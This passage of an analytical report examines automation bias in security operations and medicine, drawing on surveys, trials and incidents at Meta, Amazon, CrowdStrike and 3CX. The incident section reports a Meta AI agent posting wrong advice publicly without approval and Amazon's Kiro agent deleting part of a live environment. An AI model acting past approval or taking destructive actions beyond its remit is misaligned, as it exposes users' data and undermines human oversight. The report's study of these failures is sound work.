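*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, another vendor, which found that teams never investigate or validate 55 per cent of alerts and that only 2 per cent of organisations fully investigate them all. Both companies sell a remedy for the problem they measured, and the gap between 28 and 55 per cent suggests that the result depends heavily on whom they asked and how. The problem is probably real, though, because few teams could spend 75 minutes on every alert.

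This considerably strengthens the case for auto-closing. In the 100-email example, a team without AI that leaves a random 28 per cent of reports unread would miss about 41 attacks, compared with 30 under auto-closing. Auto-closing misses fewer attacks once the team leaves more than about one report in seven unread. But real teams tend to start with the alerts that look most serious, so the unread ones probably contain fewer attacks than a random selection would.

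A team can also use the agent to rank the queue without letting it close anything. Analysts would read the flagged emails first and then as many of the others as they had time for. Any email they didn't reach would stay open, so they could return to it if a similar one turned out to be an attack.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 research survey, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work.

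### Verdicts in everyday SOC work

Outside the trial, there is plenty of evidence that analysts use AI output, but much less on whether they catch its errors. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent 14 months in a university SOC and, during the last four months, invited experienced analysts to use their AI agent on real alerts. The analysts reused its output in their closing reports in more than 90 per cent of cases. The researchers credit the agent's design, which laid out the evidence as an analyst would, with screenshots of each lookup, so that people could verify it quickly.

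That explanation is plausible, and reviewers would be less likely to skip checking if it took less effort. But a reuse rate of 90 per cent could come from careful analysts with an accurate agent or from analysts who paste in whatever it writes. Telling them apart would require knowing how often the agent was wrong and what the analysts did in those cases.

The written reasons on a ticket may not help much either. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), 12 analysts at a European SOC had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own systems, without AI. They got 60 of 72 judgements right, where calling every case a false alarm would have scored 48, but they gave valid explanations for only 22 of the 60. In one case, 11 analysts recognised a false alarm, but only one could properly explain why. The time limit may account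 for some of the poor explanations.

An analyst who relies on a feeling that something is normal has little basis for disputing an AI's fluent written argument. If the AI also drafts the ticket, the ticket will contain a good explanation whether or not the analyst understood the case. Moosmann and colleagues did not test this, but it is a reason to be careful about treating well-written tickets as proof of review.

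Analysts seem uncomfortable sharing decisions with automated systems. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated. A year earlier, in *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, the same researchers had recommended keeping experienced analysts in the loop, which is close to the arrangement analysts like least. Analysts may put less effort into a role they don't want, though their preferences don't show which arrangement catches more attacks.

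Thurner and colleagues interviewed SOC staff, most of whom valued language models for repetitive work such as reports. A majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. As staff delegated more, they worried less about false positives and more about attacks they might miss through over-reliance. The interviewers had included over-reliance in a list of risks to discuss, so the interviews are weak evidence of how many staff would have raised it unprompted.

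The largest recent survey of AI errors in security comes from the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), about two-thirds of 536 respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the previous year. Nine per cent said it had happened more than 20 times, and 32 per cent said never. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, the vendor behind the 28 per cent figure, and SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Microsoft and Google.

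The two-thirds figure counts only the errors that teams noticed, so some of those who answered "never" may have followed bad advice without finding out. The survey also gives no figure for how often the teams consulted the AI, so 20 bad answers could be a large share or a tiny one.

Only 25 per cent of respondents said their organisation tracked recall, the share of real threats that the AI catches. In the 100-email example, auto-closing loses 20 attacks because the agent's recall is 80 per cent. At 98 per cent, it would lose only two. Unless a team measures recall, for instance by auditing a sample of closed alerts, it can't tell whether it is losing two attacks or 20.

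## Which security and IT failures followed from trusting automated output?

The SANS survey counts the times an AI tool misled a security team, but it doesn't cover what happened next. Individual incidents show some of the consequences, and the best-documented ones come from technology companies. The incidents at Meta and Amazon involved AI tools, CrowdStrike's involved conventional software, and at 3CX people rejected correct warnings. These cases became public because the damage was large or someone leaked them, so we can't use them to estimate how often engineers catch such errors in time.

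### Wrong advice on a Meta forum

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reports that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, but an employee followed it, and the resulting change exposed a large amount of company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The Guardian (2026) identifies that employee as the one who had asked the question.

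The exposure lasted about two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, and said that "no user data was mishandled". A source quoted in Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* found no evidence that anyone had used the access or made the data public.

Two people could have caught the error. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer who consulted it, but it posted the answer publicly without her review, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*. The employee who applied the advice could have tested it first, but the reports don't establish whether he did. Acting on the bad advice was an error of commission, but it is unclear whether it was automation bias, because he may have had no contrary evidence to ignore.

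A Meta spokesperson told The Guardian that a human could also give erroneous advice. That is true, but a colleague would have decided to post the advice, under a name other engineers may know, whereas nobody had decided that this answer was fit to publish. Meta's point also supports a separate check on any change that exposes this much data, because engineers may follow bad advice from any source.

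Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output" to cause a breach. That may overstate the role of trust, because Meta's internal report mentioned other issues behind the breach, according to Engadget. Those issues have not been made public.

ITPro reports that the incident prompted a security review. According to Information Age, the lesson Meta drew publicly was that engineers should stay sceptical of advice from AI agents. Alberdi et al. warned about responses like this, which treat the problem as one of attitude.

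### An outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During a six-hour outage on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account details. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 users reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" at the time.

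The company and the press disagree about how far AI was involved:

| Question | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What part did AI play? | A briefing document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting it was for. | One recent incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. |
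| What was the meeting? | A "deep dive" into the outages | A routine weekly review |
| Did the rules change? | Senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff (Financial Times). Critical deployments would get "controlled friction" (CNBC). | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI. |

Some of these claims are compatible. An engineer who asks an AI tool what to do and then types the command herself has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. "Controlled friction" could mean automated tests or a delay, with no extra approval. But the claim about senior approval directly contradicts Amazon's denial.

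Amazon links only one incident to AI. By its account, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon doesn't say which incident this was, so it may have had nothing to do with the six-hour outage. Amazon also says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. "Unrelated" is too strong, because the engineer made the error by following the tool's advice, though better limits might well have contained the damage whatever led to the error.

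The engineer was the human check, but this error would have been hard to catch. Reviewers can often check an AI's answer against its source, but here the source was an outdated wiki page, so the comparison might well have confirmed the bad advice. The engineer would have needed to notice the page's age, ask someone who knew the system, or test the change where it could do no harm. A person reading the wiki directly could have made the same mistake, although the page might have shown when it was last edited.

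Amazon says it has addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance, but doesn't describe the new guidance. Its admission about the wiki is credible because it goes against the company's interest, but the wider pattern is less certain. The Financial Times saw both versions of the briefing document, but Amazon says the newspaper later corrected some of its first claims.

### Kiro and the Cost Explorer interruption

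Three months earlier, Amazon had a similar dispute over Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, reportedly went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. According to the press account summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Kiro* entry, engineers allegedly let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the environment it was working in.

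The Stack quotes one of the four Amazon employees cited by the Financial Times as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that two recent outages had been "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames "user error" and a misconfigured role, the set of permissions the engineer was working under. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

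The two sides disagree more about blame than about events, since Amazon doesn't deny in its statements that Kiro made the change. Amazon argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual work. It could, because anyone using a role that permits deletion can delete. But the risk also depends on how likely the user is to attempt the deletion. Careful engineers might use an overly broad role for years without harm, and an agent might then cause an outage when it starts using the same role.

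If the engineer confirmed Kiro's plan without reading it, this was rubber-stamping, and a more careful engineer might have stopped the plan. If the engineer had set Kiro to act without asking, Kiro would not have presented a plan for approval. The employee's phrase "without intervention" suggests that nobody reviewed the plan, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

Afterwards, AWS added what it calls "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack points out that AWS didn't define a "peer" or say whether the rule covers AI agents' access. This measure is separate from the rules requiring a second person's approval that Amazon denies introducing for its retail engineers.

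### The validator that passed CrowdStrike's update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's sensor, a program on customers' machines that detects attacks, regularly receives new patterns of suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike says these patterns are separate from the sensor's AI models, so this was a failure of ordinary automation.

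CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company introduced a new type of pattern. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm at first because the tests and the early patterns all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value. One of two new patterns released on 19 July required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20 and crashed Windows.

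A program called the Content Validator should have caught this before release. It checked the new pattern against the definition, which wrongly listed 21 fields, and passed it. The pattern relied on the same number, so the validator could not detect the mismatch.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for going ahead: the company's tests in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the success of earlier patterns of this type. The four earlier patterns would have worked whether the sensor supplied 20 values or 21, so their success provided no evidence about the part that later failed.

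This over-reliance was in the design of the release process, unlike the usual case of a tired reviewer. An engineer who read the new pattern carefully would probably have approved it, because the fault was in how the pattern interacted with code on customers' machines. Loading it on a test computer would very likely have revealed the problem.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the machines that had received it were already crashing. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of Windows sensors to be back online.

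The company already released new versions of the sensor itself in stages. They went first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Pattern updates skipped these stages because CrowdStrike designed them for a fast response to new attacks. It has since changed the process:

1. CrowdStrike tests every new pattern, including later patterns of a type that has already passed.
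2. The pattern goes through a "canary" test, a small trial that can reveal a fault before it spreads.
3. It then moves outward through wider "rings" of machines. CrowdStrike waits at each ring and collects data on how the machines behave.
4. If it finds a problem, it withdraws the pattern. Otherwise it releases the pattern to the next ring.

If the first ring had held 1 per cent of the affected machines and the release had stopped there, about 80,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8 million. Under staged release, however, customers in the outer rings wait longer for protection against a new attack. Customers can now also choose where and when they receive pattern updates.

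CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It also planned new checks in the validator and hired two outside firms to review its code. CrowdStrike wrote the account of the technical cause, but the account is detailed and mostly unflattering to the company.

### The correct alerts that 3CX dismissed

3CX, a maker of internet phone software, made the opposite error in March 2023. Attackers had hidden malicious code in its desktop app. From 22 March, the security company SentinelOne saw a sharp rise in alerts about the app, and SentinelOne's product began to quarantine the app automatically. SentinelOne calls these alerts "behavioral detections", a term that can cover both fixed rules and machine learning.

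When customers asked on 3CX's forum about the alerts, moderators appeared to treat the alerts as SentinelOne's mistake and told customers to raise them with that company, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. On 29 March, CrowdStrike reported the attack and linked it to North Korean hackers. The next day, 3CX told customers to uninstall the app.

The human check was 3CX's own investigation of the warnings, which its chief executive, Nick Galea, described differently in two interviews. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, he said that antivirus products flagged the app "quite frequently" and "we didn't take it that seriously". He later told The Register that 3CX had not ignored the alerts, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive*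 (2023). In both interviews, he said that 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines, and found it clean. He told The Register that a second scan a few days later gave the same result.

The accounts are compatible, since a company can check an alert without taking it seriously. But the scan was probably a weak reason to dismiss the alert, because SentinelOne's product had reacted to the app's behaviour, and antivirus engines can miss new malware when they scan a file. Suppose 3CX had put the chance of a real attack at 10 per cent, and that VirusTotal clears 80 per cent of new malware and 98 per cent of harmless apps. A clean result would lower that chance only to about 8 per cent. Repeating the scan would add little evidence unless the engines had changed.

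3CX therefore relied too little on one automated tool and too much on another. Its first reaction was understandable because it had seen false alarms before. A single alert might have deserved little attention, but a sudden rise in alerts across many customers was stronger evidence.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that Mandiant, the security firm 3CX hired to investigate, found that the breach began when an employee downloaded tampered software from another company. Dismissing the alerts didn't cause the breach, but the delay gave the attackers up to another week. 3CX had over 600,000 customers, but MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, concludes that only a subset of systems was affected. The attackers went on to target defence and cryptocurrency companies. Nobody has shown how much of that harm a faster response would have prevented.

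Galea admitted that the company should have acted sooner. 3CX promised a formal plan for handling alerts, round-the-clock monitoring by outside specialists, and an isolated system for building its software. It also created a network and security department that reports directly to the chief executive. Its forum now has a section called *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where staff promise to monitor customers' reports and pass them to the company whose product raised the alert. That should clear up false positives quickly, but 3CX itself has to investigate when an alert is correct.

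Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes a more recent decision of this kind. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation under way did not need to stop.

### Where closer attention would have helped

| Type of failure | Case | Check that should have worked | Would a more attentive person have helped? |
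|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | Meta; Amazon retail | The engineer's own test of the advice | Possibly, if the engineer had a safe way to test it |
| Permission too broad | AWS Cost Explorer | Limits on the role, and approval of the agent's actions | Only if Kiro was still asking for approval |
| Validator trusted | CrowdStrike | Automated validation and testing before release | Probably not, without a trial on a real machine |
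| Alert dismissed | 3CX | Investigation of the warnings | Probably, though only after the breach had begun |

The types of failure overlap. Amazon admits that its retail systems let one engineer's mistake spread too far, and at Meta one employee's change was enough to expose the data. Both companies could have limited the damage even if their staff were no better at spotting bad advice.

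## What do clinicians do when the AI is wrong?

An engineer can often try an AI's advice on a test machine before changing the live system. A doctor can order more tests, but she eventually has to treat the patient, so she needs to notice when the advice is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied whether doctors notice by using written cases and stored images, where the right answer is known and a mistake harms nobody.

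### The Lahore trial

In the summer of 2025, a team in Lahore tested whether doctors with AI training would catch a language model's errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The 44 participants were registered doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Alongside their usual reference sources, they could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT.

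The researchers randomly gave 22 of the doctors error-free recommendations. The other 22 got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians, who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The preprint gives these results:

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
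|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group still had correct advice on half its cases. If both groups did equally well on that half, the whole gap came from the other three cases, where the unadjusted score would be about 23 points lower and accuracy on the leading diagnosis about 29 points lower. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest never saw the errors, the drop in leading-diagnosis accuracy among those who did consult it would be about 41 points.

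The trial had no group working without AI, which makes the harm hard to measure. If these doctors would have scored 78 per cent on their own, the error-free advice raised their scores by about seven points and the advice containing errors lowered them by about five. If they would have scored 73 per cent, the advice containing errors did no overall harm, and the entire gap came from the benefit of good advice. The trial shows convincingly that the quality of the advice changed the doctors' answers. It is less clear how often they abandoned a correct diagnosis of their own rather than accepted a wrong one because they had no better idea.

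Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so we can't tell whether it helped, only that it didn't eliminate automation bias. Qazi and his colleagues have since tested warning cues as a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

Written cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use fixed texts or structured tasks, while a real consultation unfolds over time. In a written case, somebody has already chosen the relevant facts. In a real consultation, the doctor can ask another question, notice that the patient looks worse than the notes suggest, or wait a day for a blood result, and any of these might expose bad advice. The doctor may also have much less time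 than the 12.5 minutes per case that the trial allowed.

The errors were also far more common than they would be in a useful tool. Three of the six recommendations were wrong, which should make a careful doctor suspicious. The research on rare targets suggests that she might miss a larger share of errors if they were rarer, but the average loss would still be smaller. If 5 per cent of recommendations were wrong and each wrong one lowered her score by the same 23 points, her average score would fall by just over one point.

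### Mammograms with the wrong category

An older experiment shows how much experience can matter. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to put mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious they look. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists categorised correctly was roughly:

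| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well, so a hospital could not have used those cases to predict which radiologists would reject a wrong suggestion. Even the most experienced group correctly read fewer than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled wrongly.

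Sánchez (2026) reviews this experiment, the Lahore trial and other studies of AI in diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That criticism seems fair here, because radiologists reading images for an experiment don't have a patient's earlier scans or a colleague's second reading. Still, the drop is large enough that the result is hard to dismiss.

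### Moving part of the way towards the AI

A radiologist choosing a category has to accept or reject the AI's suggestion. When the answer is a number, a clinician can also move part of the way towards the AI's figure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how far pathologists moved. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first did this alone and then, after a two-week break, did it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit.

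The errors came from a working AI system. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some images came from different sources than its training data.

The study separates automation bias from anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. Suppose a sample contains 20 per cent tumour cells, and the laboratory needs at least 25 per cent for a DNA test. Working alone, a pathologist correctly estimates 20. The AI says 40, and with its help she settles on 30. The usual measure of how far she moved is:

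Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Here the weight is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the AI, and 1 means she adopted its number. Her own estimate was on the right side of the 25 per cent line and she crossed it after wrong advice, so Rosbach and colleagues would count this as automation bias. The laboratory might then test a sample with too little tumour DNA and get a false negative. If she had stopped at 24, the AI would still have moved her estimate towards its own, but she would have stayed on the right side of the line.

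The AI improved the pathologists' estimates overall. Automation bias, by this definition, occurred in about 7 per cent of their AI-assisted estimates, or roughly 39 of 560. The 560 include estimates where the AI was right or the pathologist was wrong to begin with, so the 7 per cent understates how often pathologists gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. If a quarter of the estimates paired a correct first answer with a wrong AI, for example, the pathologists would have given up their answer in 28 per cent of those cases. They might have changed some of those answers without any advice, because tumour cells are hard to estimate by eye. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so it is unclear how many.

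The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the pathologist's own first estimate did. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but they cite research suggesting that it is rational to give advice a weight of about 0.5 when it is well intentioned and independent. People usually move only about 30 per cent of the way towards the advice. Whether the pathologists moved too far therefore depends on how accurate the AI was on each image.

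Time pressure didn't make pathologists abandon correct answers more often, although the study saw so few of these reversals that it could easily have missed a moderate increase. When they did abandon a correct answer under time pressure, their estimates ended up further from the truth. They also gave the AI's number more weight when hurried. This supports the idea that people under time pressure rely more on automation.

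### Colonoscopy on days without AI

Working with AI might also change how well doctors perform when the AI is switched off. The most widely discussed evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer if not removed. AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared results at four Polish centres before and after they introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

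| Period and method | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support.

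The before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of AI, because something else changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The centres performed 795 of the study's colonoscopies before AI and 1,382 afterwards. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been busier and more tired.

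Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the fall remained. But they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could only partly adjust for that. They also had no record of how long endoscopists spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean (unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones). A group of similar centres that didn't introduce AI would have helped separate these causes, because the end of screening would have affected them too.

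Detection was also lower than expected on days when endoscopists used AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If nothing else had changed, AI should have raised detection at the Polish centres from 28 per cent to about 36, but the centres found adenomas in only 25 per cent of patients examined with AI. A change in the patients would explain low detection both with and without AI, but so would endoscopists paying less attention in general.

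Even if AI caused the fall, it may not have eroded anyone's skill. The endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and the second period ended about three months after AI arrived. In discussing other possible causes, Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced people's skills are unlikely to change much in so short a time. If so, reduced effort on days without AI is a more plausible explanation than lost ability. The endoscopists also found nearly the same number of advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, before and after AI arrived, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

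### What happened when the AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested this more directly in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

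| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group improved with AI. Neither group performed significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. Pedersen and colleagues propose that the Polish effect was temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether.

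That would reconcile the two studies, but the Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a meaningful decline. For experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23. They gained nothing measurable from AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to those.

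Pedersen and colleagues describe a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues in which endoscopists' unaided detection held steady over three years of AI use. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a "reassuring signal". But the endoscopists may have improved through practice over those three years, which could hide some loss from relying on AI. The colonoscopy evidence is therefore consistent with a short-term drop in attention but doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill.

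### Good advice that doctors don't use

Doctors also ignore AI when it is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent, according to Sánchez.

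The physicians would have done much better if they had copied the model's answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they spent about 519 seconds on each case with the model and 565 without it, so they didn't save much time either. They may not have benefited more because they distrusted the model, or because they didn't know how to get a good answer out of it, whereas the Lahore doctors received finished recommendations. Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists gave correct AI advice too little weight.

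These findings seem to contradict the Lahore trial, but the same group of doctors can rely on AI too much and too little. Suppose a group diagnoses 100 patients. The doctors alone would be right about 70, the AI is right about 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 24 cases the AI is right and the doctor is wrong, and in 14 the reverse is true. The result depends on what the doctors do when they disagree with the AI:

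| When they disagree, doctors | Own mistakes corrected | AI errors adopted | Patients diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the AI | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Follow it a quarter of the time, at random | 6 | 3.5 | 72.5 |
| Follow it half the time, at random | 12 | 7 | 75 |
| Always follow it | 24 | 14 | 80 |
| Follow it only when it is right | 24 | 0 | 94 |

Doctors who follow the AI in half of the cases where they disagree with it adopt seven of its errors and leave 12 of their own uncorrected. A study that plants wrong advice will measure only the seven adopted errors, while comparing doctors with the AI's own score will mainly reveal the 12 uncorrected ones. If training simply makes these doctors more sceptical, and they follow the AI in only a quarter of disagreements, they will adopt half as many of its errors but diagnose fewer patients correctly.

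The large gain comes from knowing when to follow the AI, which people find difficult. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise with second-year medical students, the AI helped most where the students were weakest, but they couldn't reliably tell whether it was helping or misleading them. This is unsurprising, because students who could easily spot a wrong diagnosis would need the AI less.

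### Who is most affected?

Less experienced clinicians seem more likely to be misled by the AI's errors, but they have the most to gain from its help. The least experienced radiologists did worst when the AI suggested the wrong category, and Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI. In Norway, however, only the less experienced endoscopists found more polyps with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees and early-career doctors first. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also links training with AI to better results later, though it studied only six endoscopists.

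Novices may have done so badly with AI in one study and so well in another because the tasks were different. When the AI marks a harmless fold in the bowel, the endoscopist can look again and dismiss it within a few seconds. A novice has more trouble rejecting a wrong category on a mammogram, because choosing the right one takes the skill she lacks. Hospitals might therefore reasonably give trainees AI that points to things they can check, and be more careful with AI that gives them a conclusion.

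Experience offers only partial protection. The Polish endoscopists were all veterans, and the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Confidence is also a poor guide. Pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who felt confident after seeing its estimate had relied on it more. A clinician may be sure of an AI-assisted answer because it matches the AI's output.

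AI's record is best in narrow detection tasks. Sánchez cites the Swedish MASAI trial, in which AI-supported screening found more breast cancers than standard reading, and he found no comparable benefit in open-ended diagnosis. But in these detection tasks, an AI that misses a growth gives the doctor nothing to check, so she has to search the unmarked parts of the image as carefully as if she were working alone.

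Few clinical studies compare errors of omission and commission in the same people. In Microsoft's phishing trial, only the wrong "not malicious" verdicts clearly misled analysts. Doctors may show the same pattern when a false alarm leads them to look more closely. But the Lahore doctors made mistakes after the model gave them a specific diagnosis, which suggests that a wrong answer with a plausible explanation can do as much harm as a failure to flag a problem.

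## Where has unchecked output harmed patients or denied them care?

Outside experiments like these, software output can affect patients as a warning or guide during treatment, as text in the medical record, or as an insurer's reason to stop paying. Several of these systems have made documented errors, but it is much harder to find proof that someone trusted an error and a patient was harmed as a result.

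### Sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the organs start to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent increase in mortality. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, offers hospitals a model that scores patients for sepsis risk so that staff can treat them earlier. The first version was a regression model, a statistical formula with fixed weights. Nurses and doctors check the model's output by judging whether each alert is real, and they must also notice sepsis in patients who set off no alert.

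Wong and colleagues (2021) found that the first version missed most patients with sepsis and raised alerts for many who didn't have it. Evaluations usually measure performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs that varied widely between evaluations, from 0.47, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, to 0.83.

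Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, a machine-learning model that trains on each hospital's own patients and uses a newer definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These results are clearly better than the worst earlier ones, but the model still produced many alerts, only a small share of which were for real sepsis.

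Because sepsis is uncommon, a model with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the model flags 80 per cent of them and 15 per cent of everyone else. Staff get about 183 alerts, of which 40 are real. The model misses the other ten patients with sepsis, who are among the 817 with no alert. Staff who learn from experience will correctly conclude that most alerts are false and that patients without an alert almost never have sepsis. Both conclusions make it easier to miss a patient who needs antibiotics.

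The same study advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients, plan how to handle false positives, and silence some alerts. It notes that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them first. Silencing alerts would spare staff many interruptions, but it carries the same risk as when a security team disables detection rules.

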